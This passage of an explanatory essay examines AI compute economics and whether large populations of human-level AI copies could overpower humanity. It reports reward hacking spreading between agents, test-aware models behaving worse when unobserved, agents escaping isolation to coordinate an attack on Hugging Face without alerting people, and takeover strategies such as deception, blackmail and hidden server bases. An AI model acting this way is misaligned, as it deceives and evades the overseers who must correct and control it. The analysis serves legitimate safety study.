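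Ruiloba Portilla's figures for GPQA Diamond imply that training should get about 54% of the compute, since a factor of 10 in training is worth a factor of 14 in inference. The best split would give one side ten times as much as the other only if the exchange rate were far more lopsided than any in the table.

Epoch started from a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. That is 36 trillion a year, which takes about as much compute as training a model of the same size on 12 trillion tokens. Leading models were then training on roughly 10 trillion. By October 2025 Epoch's estimate for OpenAI had risen to 19 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, serving customers with a model trained on 20 trillion tokens would take as much compute in about three days as pre-training it did. OpenAI nevertheless used only 44% of its chips for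 inference, because it was spending so much on research and development. Inference and training therefore remained roughly balanced across the company as a whole, but inference used far more compute than pre-training a single model.

The result assumes that the developer knows how much people will use the model and can still usefully trade training compute against the compute needed to run it. Where the result holds, a developer whose model needs very long chains of thought has a strong reason to pay for training that shortens them.

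### One percent as many workers

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) that longer thinking would reduce the number of copies. He revised the argument in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025). Suppose training stalls at about GPT-5's level, and developers get further improvements by using 100 times more inference per task. The chips that trained the model can then do only 1% as many tasks at once as they could with an equally capable model that didn't need the extra thinking. Amodei's "millions" of copies would become tens of thousands.

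The chips can still run as many streams of output as before, but each stream takes 100 times as long to finish a task. Ord notes that this might be better described as a slowdown than as a drop in the number of copies. Amodei's copies, which were supposed to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, would work at 0.1 to 1 times human speed. Either way, the chips do a hundredth of the work, and Epoch AI's 7 million human-equivalent workers would fall to 70,000. Long reasoning also fills up memory, so in practice the chips run fewer streams too.

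Part of this reduction had already happened by 2025. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and Epoch's figure of 7 million accounts for the long reasoning GPT-5 needed on METR's software tasks.

The factor of 100 also depends on the mix of tasks. As Ord points out, a developer can adjust inference to the task, and might use 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem but no extra on a routine letter. If only one task in ten needs 100 times the inference, the average inference per task rises about 11-fold, and the chips can do about 9% as many tasks rather than 1%.

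A model that gets the same ability from training would usually take more compute to run too. The version published by Forethought gives a rule of thumb that 100 times more inference is worth about 25 times more training. If a developer divided that extra training equally between parameters and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, the model would have five times as many parameters, and each token would take five times as much compute. On the same chips, the model that thinks for longer would provide 5% as many workers as the larger one. But the developer would have needed 25 times as many chips to train the larger model in the same time. If each model runs on all the chips that trained it, the larger one provides 500 times as many workers. A developer that reaches human-level ability by inference scaling starts with a smaller workforce because each worker needs more compute and the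 developer didn't have to build such a large cluster.

Recent progress fits Ord's premise better on some tasks than on others. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected 138 prices for running 93 models on GPQA Diamond, and smaller samples for a mathematics test and a software test. They found that scores on GPQA Diamond would have improved only about half as fast if the cost of running the test had stayed fixed. Holding the cost fixed made much less difference on the other two tests. They suggest that mathematics and programming benefited more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

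### When AI costs more than people

Ord also concludes that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace, because each tenfold increase in inference could raise a system's cost by up to ten times. People had generally expected these systems to cost much less than human labor, so that a developer could deploy them at a profit, buy more chips, and run still more copies. If the systems cost more than human labor, Ord argues, researchers could study them for a while and governments could see them demonstrated before they changed the economy.

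Ryan Kidd had made a similar argument a month before Ord, in the January 2025 essay *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. Kidd's example was o3, OpenAI's successor to o1. At its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Kidd thought Karnofsky's scenario would be much less plausible if human-level copies were as expensive to run as o3. Kidd expected new models to cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had assumed, which would reduce Karnofsky's 300 million copies to 300,000. Kidd became less worried about AI that wins by numbers or speed, and slightly more worried about AI that is cleverer than people.

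At $2 per chip-hour, $3,000 pays for 1,500 hours on an H100. The 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used for inference in 2025 could have solved only 320 of these puzzles an hour. But $3,000 was the price of o3's best score. According to the chart that Forethought reproduces, an average online worker scores about 75%, and o3 scored 76% at a much cheaper setting and 88% at the most expensive one, so most of the money went on the last 12 percentage points.

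One reader pointed out in a comment on Kidd's essay that running huge numbers of copies in parallel is a way of scaling inference. The chips that run a thousand copies trying different approaches to a problem could instead let one copy think a thousand times longer. A developer, or an AI system that controlled the developer's chips, could choose either use depending on the job. Another reader accepted that rogue AI or terrorists might not be able to afford enough inference, but thought a leading developer could still run many very fast copies by switching its research chips to inference.

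### Long reasoning as training data

The strongest reply to Kidd came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, in the comments on the essay. Gwern argued that the main purpose of a model like o1 is to produce training data for the next model, not to serve customers. When o1 solves a problem after a long search, the developer can cut out the dead ends and train a new model on the clean solution. The new model then reaches the answer with much less searching. If a model costs 1,000 times too much to deploy, the developer can keep it private and repeat this process until the cost is 100 times too much, then 10 times, and eventually less than it was at the start.

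DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows how this can work. Its neural network suggested moves, and a tree search called the network thousands of times to look ahead before choosing one. The search made the program play better but needed far more computing power. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, so that it could find some of them immediately, and ran the search again with the improved network. Ord reports that after 36 hours the program surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol, and that it kept improving for 40 days.

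After training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. Training had therefore taught the network to play at a roughly professional level without search, though search still added more than 2,000 points. If language models behave the same way, developers will be able to cheaply run abilities that are expensive to run today, but the best performance will still require a lot of thinking.

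Language models may not behave in the same way as Go systems. A game of Go has a clear winner, which shows whether the search did well. Mathematics and programming offer a similar signal, but nobody can reliably score a business strategy or historical analysis. Ord lists several other ways the process could fail for language models: it might stop producing improvements after a few rounds, need a bigger model each time, or take years of engineering. In October 2025 Ord added that nobody had yet seen a developer use the method successfully on language models, which is a reason for caution. Ruiloba Portilla found the necessary conditions in place by August 2026, since developers were training smaller models and reasoning had become much cheaper to generate, but outsiders can't see whether any developer is running the full process.

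A simpler version, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's reasoning, is already well established. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) names it as one reason models get cheaper. Developers have also trained models to reason more concisely. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to answer about 27% of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to do the same. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third.

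Gwern's reply may even imply more copies than before. Generating reasoning for training takes a lot of chips, and the developer still has them when training ends. If the trained model needs little thinking, the developer can run it on a cluster built for a much heavier load.

### How fast does a given ability get cheaper?

Prices are the best available evidence of how long extended thinking will stay expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how quickly the cost of reaching the same score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens a model used on a test by the price per token, so their estimates include the cost of the extra tokens used in longer thinking. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on the mathematics test. They summarize the overall decline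 as 5- to 10-fold a year. The estimate for the software test was 4.7-fold a year, but it was based on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall in cost.

*The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), found a faster fall. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The report's most striking example is also on GPQA Diamond. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts the cost of scoring 75% with o3 at 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004, about 725 times less according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). That drop is unusually large, since a 13-fold annual fall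 would reduce the cost less than 50-fold over the same period.

The time it takes to undo a cost increase is the logarithm of the increase divided by the logarithm of the yearly fall. For Ord's factor of 100 and Kidd's factor of 1,000, this gives:

| Yearly fall in cost | Source of the rate | Years to undo 100 times | Years to undo 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 times | Emberson and Roodman | 1.8 | 2.7 |
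| 10 times | Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 3 times | Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms only | 4.2 | 6.3 |

The last row shows what matters for how many workers a fixed set of chips can run. Some causes of falling prices don't increase that number. When competition reduces a company's profit margin, customers pay less, but each task takes as much computation as before. Cheaper hardware lets a developer buy more chips, but doesn't make its existing chips do more.

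Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They used models with downloadable weights because any company can serve them, so competition keeps profits low. They then adjusted for falling hardware prices. The remaining decline was about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include distillation and better training data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their GPQA Diamond figure of 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Undoing a 100-fold increase would take about 11 years at the low end of that interval and a little over two at the high end.

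However, developers keep adding chips. If a company's computing capacity triples every year, as Epoch AI expected OpenAI's to do in 2026, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for each task to a third every year, the amount of work the company can do grows ninefold each year. If longer thinking had cut the number of copies it could run to 1%, that number would be back to its original level in about 2.1 years.

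Other estimates of the fall in price are even higher. Ruiloba Portilla calculated that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Weighting the same trends by their precision gave a factor of 32,000, which dropped to 27 when one set of models was left out, so the method is fragile. The rate also differs by level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond, but only 1.7 for the lowest. If that pattern holds, a new ability gets cheaper fastest just after it appears, which would shorten the period in which human-level AI is scarce.

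Prices may fall more slowly for real work than for benchmark tasks. According to Epoch AI, small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle elsewhere. Models below some number of parameters may also work poorly as general agents, however developers train them.

### What the best models cost

All these rates describe the price of an ability that some model already has. The price of the best ability available can rise at the same time, because each new record may require much more thinking than the last. Gundlach and colleagues give an example: if inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as much of it, setting the new record costs 10 times as much. In their data, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This estimate comes from only five to seven record-setting models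 on each test.

In a December 2025 essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord looked for the same effect in AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. He used a chart from METR that shows how long a task each model could complete half the time at different levels of spending, with task length measured by how long the task takes a person. Dividing the spending by this length gives an hourly rate that can be compared with the $120 an hour that METR's chart implies for a human software engineer.

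| Model | Best hourly rate | Rate on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its performance levels off |
| GPT-5 | about $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 on 1.5-hour tasks |

On tasks at the limit of its ability, o3 seemed to cost almost three times as much as a person and still failed half the time. Models that could do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that the cost of the best performance was rising faster than the length of the tasks.

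The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. METR apparently estimated the costs of the OpenAI models from the price of the older o1, and Ord warns that the true costs could be several times lower. The method may also overstate the cost of a typical task. A model's score on this chart depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, and the budget has to cover those. Dividing that budget by the shorter task length makes an hour of work look more expensive than it was.

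A different objection, from Epoch AI, is that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best when it came out, so the comparison can't show how much cheaper the same work became afterwards. Suppose copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Ord's evidence is about the cost of the newest abilities, so it is compatible with Epoch's evidence that a given ability gets cheaper over time.

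More recent prices show both patterns. According to the news site Forkast, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September 2026 at an unchanged price of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, but cut the charge for rereading stored text by 75%. A day later, Google released its smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash at introductory prices less than a tenth as high. Customers seem to be moving toward cheaper models. Fortune (2026), using data from the payments company Ramp, reported that American businesses were paying an average of 68 cents per million tokens, down from $1.15 in March, and that the most advanced models' share of their usage had dropped from 53% to 45% in about a month.

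Even at Fable's prices, AI would be cheaper than people on many tasks. At $50 per million, the tokens GPT-5 needed for a day of METR's software tasks would cost between $40 and $400, while a $120-an-hour engineer costs $960 for eight hours. This is a rough comparison, because a newer model may use more tokens, especially on harder work. Developers are also willing to pay for more inference when the work is valuable enough. Edelman and Emberson of Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

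Karnofsky's scenario requires AI that can do what people can do, which is a fixed level of ability. The price of that ability should therefore fall quickly once a developer has reached it, even if the most advanced models keep getting more expensive. If longer thinking made human-level AI workers 100 times more expensive to run, they would be scarce at first, and people would have perhaps two to four years before falling prices cancelled out the increase. Even so, developers have so many chips that the number of workers could still be large. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open models.

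## Could a large population of human-level copies overpower humanity?

AI systems wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to defeat them, Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, if there were hundreds of millions of them. By defeat he means that the systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had already described how a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, might do this by inventing new weapons or manipulating people. Karnofsky's argument works without superintelligence:

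1. The AI systems are about as good as skilled people at any work that a person can do from a computer.
2. Running a copy costs so little compared with training that the developer can run hundreds of millions at once.
3. The population keeps growing, because the copies earn money to pay for more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip.
4. The copies share the goal of taking power from humanity.
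5. They work together to achieve it.
6. They can turn this work into physical power, starting with servers that nobody can shut down and going on to factories and weapons.

If all of this is true, the copies rival human civilization in numbers and resources and could overpower it.

The gap between training and running costs supports the claims about the number of copies and, less firmly, its growth, since growth also depends on somebody supplying more chips. It gives no reason to think the copies would be hostile, would cooperate, or could control anything physical. Karnofsky assumes hostility without arguing for it. He asks readers to suppose that people keep building AI systems that want to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", and then considers whether those systems could succeed.

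### Could people switch them off?

People control the data centers where the copies run and the electricity they use. Karnofsky accepts that if the copies' aims became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. He expects hostile copies to behave well until they have a "headquarters", meaning property where they can run servers safely. They might use promises, deception or blackmail to recruit people to rent it for them. They might also pretend to do normal work on their developer's servers, or make a deal with a government. The headquarters could then grow until people hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

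However, a secret headquarters could hold only a tiny part of the population. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 implies about 15 human-equivalent workers per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 10,000 hidden chips would run 150,000 workers, while 300 million workers would need 20 million chips, more than were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Nearly all the copies would have to stay on hardware that its owners could reach. They would be safe only if people didn't notice the danger or were unwilling to turn off systems their businesses relied on.

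The copies would also need people to generate electricity, replace broken chips and run factories. Karnofsky replies that they could hire human allies and operate robots and military equipment remotely. Amodei makes a similar point, adding that people already do plenty of work for others they have never met. This answer is convincing for renting a building or ordering parts, but much less so for making advanced chips, which takes specialized factories and suppliers in many countries. Copies that defeated humanity before robots could do this work would gradually lose the hardware they run on.

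Hostile copies would therefore have a reason to wait. In Karnofsky's main scenario, they work normally for a long time while companies and armed forces give them control of more robots, drones and decisions. On this view, the danger is greatest well after training ends, once people have put AI systems in charge of much of the economy.

### Three sizes of population

The published estimates of the number of workers differ so much that Karnofsky's argument works for some of them and fails for others. The table uses three estimates: 100,000, which Epoch AI got by comparing OpenAI's hardware with human brains; 7 million, which Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5; and 300 million, which is Karnofsky's figure. The last column again assumes 15 workers per chip.

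| Workers | Comparable human group | Share of the world's 5 billion working-age people | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | the staff of one large technology company | 0.002% | 6,700 |
| 7 million | more than twice the US armed forces, including reserves | 0.14% | 470,000 |
| 300 million | most of the population of the United States | 6% | 20 million |

A population of 100,000 human-level workers could do serious damage, as a large, hostile company could, but it couldn't overpower humanity by numbers alone. To take over, it would have to grow enormously, find powerful allies or become much more capable than people.

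Seven million AI workers could staff the research, hacking and propaganda operations of a major power. People of working age would outnumber them by about 700 to 1, so a takeover would depend on what the AI workers already controlled. With 300 million AI workers, the ratio would be 17 to 1, and it would become reasonable to compare them with human civilization. Amodei thinks 50 million would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if they chose to, but he assumes that each is more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

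If more chips and better algorithms together increased a company's AI workforce ninefold a year, it would grow from 7 million workers to 300 million in about 1.7 years, or from 100,000 to 300 million in about 3.6 years. For most of this time, people would be paying for the chips and could stop paying.

### What is different about copies

Copies of one model share the same weights, so a flaw from training is present in all of them, whereas the people in an army of 7 million all have different characters.

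Suppose that each of 7 million human employees has an independent 1% chance of being willing to join a coup. About 70,000 would be willing, and the other 6.93 million could report them. Now suppose that a company runs 7 million copies of one AI model, and that the training run had a 1% chance of producing a model that would join a coup. There is a 99% chance that none of the copies is willing and a 1% chance that all of them are. The average number of willing participants is 70,000 in both cases, but only the copies could plausibly all be on the same side.

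Real copies aren't quite so uniform, because what a model does depends on its instructions and on what it has read during the task. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, three to eight agents in a simulated market, each told to maximize its own profit, agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every private channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Similar agents may therefore be able to cooperate without exchanging messages, which would make cutting off their communication a weaker safeguard.

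The same similarity can ruin a group's plans. Agents that managed jobs on a system with limited capacity all flooded it with requests to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Agents with identical weights also came into conflict. Anthropic told three agents running the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other's work. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, one of the newest models, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Copies with different jobs can have opposing goals, so a united takeover would require a goal that overrode their separate instructions.

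### Can one copy corrupt the others?

Even if most copies behave well at first, they might learn bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, focusing on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check.

Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade code written merely to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted each one. The results below are for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

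| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work (agent working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest submissions from teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by an AI that rejected nearly every cheat | 34% |

Even in the first round, when the record was still empty and gave no example to follow, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it.

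To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbors, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

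The evidence is less clear on whether agents keep cheating. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate of cheating fell to 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

Vaid's results are strong evidence that agents copy one another, but the behavior they copied was minor. Seeing a cheat also helped them, because it showed them code that passed a test they couldn't pass without cheating. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Nothing in the results suggests that a wish to overthrow humanity would spread the same way. Training also made a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported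 the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. If a model resists bad examples, all its copies will too.

### Copies that organized themselves

In July 2026, AI agents formed a large organization that nobody had planned. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tests and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of these joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved were instances of a single research model and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

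The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They developed rules for dividing up work, putting risky changes on hold and proving who had written a message. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Others gave up their own chance of passing the test so that the group could learn from an experiment. Wijk and colleagues believe the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done, even if it ran for a very long time.

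Nobody had given these agents a common hostile goal. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and most were looking for a way to fool the scoring system. This shared problem was enough to get hundreds of them to cooperate. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which may partly explain their cooperation here.

Their coordination had obvious weaknesses. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and some agents overwrote one another's work. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process ended them. The attack soon lost momentum, which suggests that switching off even part of such a group can badly disrupt it, at least when the group hasn't prepared for this.

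Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that individually safe agents don't always form a safe group. He also warns that bad behavior agents pick up during a task may be correlated across copies.

### Would other AI systems or early warnings stop them?

People might be able to rely on some AI systems to restrain others. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the most computing power of the five largest developers, but less than a third of the group's total. If its model turned hostile, the other four developers together could run more AI workers than OpenAI could, as long as their own models stayed loyal.

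Amodei doubts that AI systems from different developers would keep one another in check. Developers train and align their models with similar methods, which could fail in similar ways, and many systems may derive from a few base models. He adds that a small number of hostile systems might still win if they had technologies that favor the attacker. Karnofsky thinks the outcome depends on the total strength of AI systems compared with people, so having many developers doesn't help if their systems cooperate against people.

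But some evidence suggests that failures differ between developers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to cheat where OpenAI's models often did. These differences may not be stable, though. Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Even copies of the same model can restrain one another to some extent. In a Google DeepMind experiment that the news site tbreak describes, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One of them found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and fake solutions spread to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Some agents then examined the fakes, warned the others, refused to continue and filed complaints, all without human prompting. According to Vaid, however, they lacked the tools to stop the cheating.

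At OpenAI, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in, although many had recognized that it was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting people, none of which did.

Incidents like these are the early warnings people would hope for before a takeover attempt. Karnofsky expects some warnings but doesn't think they would be enough, because revolutions also have warning signs and can still break out quickly once the rebels see a chance of winning. The comparison is imperfect because civil wars divide a population, whereas nearly everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so would have a reason to resist it. Even so, people may not act quickly, since shutting down AI systems would be expensive and they would disagree about how serious the warnings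 were.

Tests before release may also miss the danger. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered another model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being tested, it behaved worse. A hostile model might pass every test and then act differently in all its copies after release.

### Can numbers make up for quality?

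Some problems are hard to solve by adding more workers. Anthropic had groups of four agents make decisions such as whom to hire. Each agent knew some facts that the others didn't, and the group could reach the right answer only by combining these facts. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

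Large groups are better suited to work that divides easily. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and shared what they learned. They found 266 flaws with the model Mythos Preview, more than six times the 41 they found with the less capable Opus 4.8, so the agents' ability mattered as well as their number. A takeover would involve some work that divides easily, such as searching for weaknesses, but also plans that depend on secrecy and timing, which are hard to divide.

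Another researcher at Open Philanthropy argued in 2023 that the cost gap might even make the arrival of powerful AI safer, if numbers can make up for some lack of quality. In this argument, AI would first outperform human researchers by doing a huge amount of mediocre or specialized thinking, which people could check.

The researcher began by estimating how much output the world could get from the largest model it could afford to train. Suppose a quarter of the world's AI chips, which then provided about 10²¹ FLOP per second, spent a year training one model on 20 tokens per parameter. Each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, which the researcher doubled to 4 because chips reach only about half their peak speed. With p for the number of parameters:

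- training budget: 10²¹ × (3 × 10⁷ seconds) = 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP
- training cost: 3 × 4 × 20 × p² = 240p², which gives a model of about 1.1 × 10¹³ parameters
- output on the same chips: 10²¹ / (4 × 1.1 × 10¹³) = about 23 million tokens a second

A smaller model would produce more tokens on the same chips, so 23 million tokens per second is a minimum for any model the world could train this way. That is enough to run about 460,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each.

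The world has far fewer AI researchers than that. If each token were worth as much as a second of a researcher's thinking, AI would already be doing much more research than all of them together, so it should overtake them while a token is still worth considerably less. It would make up the difference by reasoning for longer, dividing problems among copies, and producing many answers before choosing one. Each step would be simple enough for a person to follow, so people could supervise AI that was already doing valuable work, including research on how to control later systems.

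The researcher attached several conditions to this argument. Models must keep needing large amounts of training data, and large amounts of weak thinking must be able to replace smaller amounts of good thinking. AI might also be far better than people at some subjects and worse at others, in which case people might not understand its reasoning where it was strongest. If developers trained whole groups of copies on their final results, the copies might learn to communicate in codes that people couldn't read. Even at best, the researcher expected the period of mediocre AI to be short, so people would have to use that period to gain time or make AI safer.

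The quantity estimate has proved conservative. The minimum grows with the square root of available computing power, so the hardware operating at the end of 2025 would raise it to about 45 million tokens a second, but OpenAI alone was already producing about 220 million. Much as the researcher predicted, reasoning models reach good answers through long chains of written steps.

"Mediocre" fits these models less well because their abilities are so uneven. Amodei wrote in his 2026 essay that models were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. Months later, when Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game, the results had incomprehensible controls and ran at unplayable speeds. Developers also reward some models for the final results of long reasoning. After OpenAI's o3 appeared, the researcher thought this practice might have largely undermined the hope that developers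 would train models on individual steps, but still expected people to be able to follow the reasoning.

The investigation at OpenAI tested that expectation in practice. The agents had written out their reasoning, and many had openly described what they were doing and why. But there were about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and the three investigators couldn't read them all. They spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing on having other AI agents read them, and later found that these agents had made mistakes. The agents reading the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

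## How much would many copies speed up AI research?

Many copies would speed up AI research by much less than in proportion to their number, because they would often repeat one another's work and would all need chips for experiments. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably already improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mostly because of AI.

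A population of copies too small to overpower humanity might still become dangerous by doing research. A hundred thousand human-level workers couldn't win by numbers, but their developer might well have them design their successor. People would have until that successor is finished to find out whether the model is misaligned. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to get from human-level AI to a system far beyond any person. If copies make the research 5 times as fast, it takes two years. If they make it 50 times as fast, it takes about ten weeks, while audits, court cases and new laws still take as long as they did before.

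### A loop that runs on existing chips

When copies find better algorithms, each task takes less computation, so the same chips can run more copies. The next model may also be better at research. The new copies then look for further improvements. Researchers call a runaway version of this loop an intelligence explosion, or a software-only intelligence explosion if it happens without additional chips.

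Better algorithms have recently cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer that can run 7 million human-equivalent AI workers could run 21 million on the same chips a year later. If the original 7 million doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the developer could run 63 million by then. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much the additional workers contribute.

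### Why twice the compute can give more than twice the output

Epoch AI has a separate argument for accelerating growth, called "train once, deploy many", which works even if algorithms stay the same. A developer with twice the compute can run twice as many copies and also train a better model for all of them to use.

Let T be the compute used for training and I the compute used to run copies. Epoch makes two assumptions:

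- With the same model, twice as many copies produce twice as much output.
- If the developer multiplies training compute by x, it can divide inference compute by x^c and still get the same output.

Together these give a simple formula:

**output = constant × I × T^c**

Doubling both kinds of compute therefore multiplies output by 2^(1 + c). Epoch's studies of the trade-off between training and inference suggest that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty, so doubling both would quadruple output. A human workforce can't become more productive in this way, because each additional worker needs a separate education.

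Epoch then imagines an economy in which AI systems make computer chips and use all of them to make more chips. With K for the number of chips and q for the share used for training:

- dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c
- dT/dt = q × K

Each doubling of the chips also doubles the training compute, which multiplies the chips' growth rate by 2^c. In the case Epoch plots, c is 1, q is one half, and both quantities start at 1. The equations then reach infinity in about 2.3 times the time the first doubling would take at the starting growth rate.

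No real economy could do this, and Epoch describes several limits. Developers can usually trade training against inference over only a few orders of magnitude. This limit alone doesn't refute the argument, because a developer can increase both together and keep their ratio within a fixed range. But every product needs some minimum amount of computation, and beyond some point more training no longer improves the work. Output then stops growing faster than compute. The toy economy also leaves out falling prices and worn-out chips, and building chip factories takes years.

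For research, the weakest assumption is that twice as many copies produce twice as much.

### Many copies, the same ideas

Suppose progress grows with the number of copies to the power 0.5. Then 100 times as many copies make 10 times as much progress, and 10,000 times as many make 100 times as much. This exponent is illustrative, but there are good reasons to expect the real one to be below 1. Some steps can't begin until others have finished. Copies with the same weights also tend to have the same ideas. For example, 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code.

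A faster copy doesn't lose productivity by splitting work across a team. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares a researcher who gets a team of ten with one who lives ten days for every day that passes outside. The second gets much more done, because a team of ten never does ten times the work of one person.

A developer that wants faster research may run far fewer copies than its hardware allows, because fewer copies can each run faster. The 1,000 chips in Dean's example could run either 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 copies that are 30 times as fast. If progress is proportional to speed and to the square root of the number of copies, the fast copies make about 1.4 times as much progress, even though they write far less in total. The slow copies make more progress only if the exponent on the number of copies is above about 0.56, instead of the 0.5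 that a square root implies.

### Chips for experiments

Even very fast copies have to wait for experiments. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train some models to see if it works, which takes chips and time.

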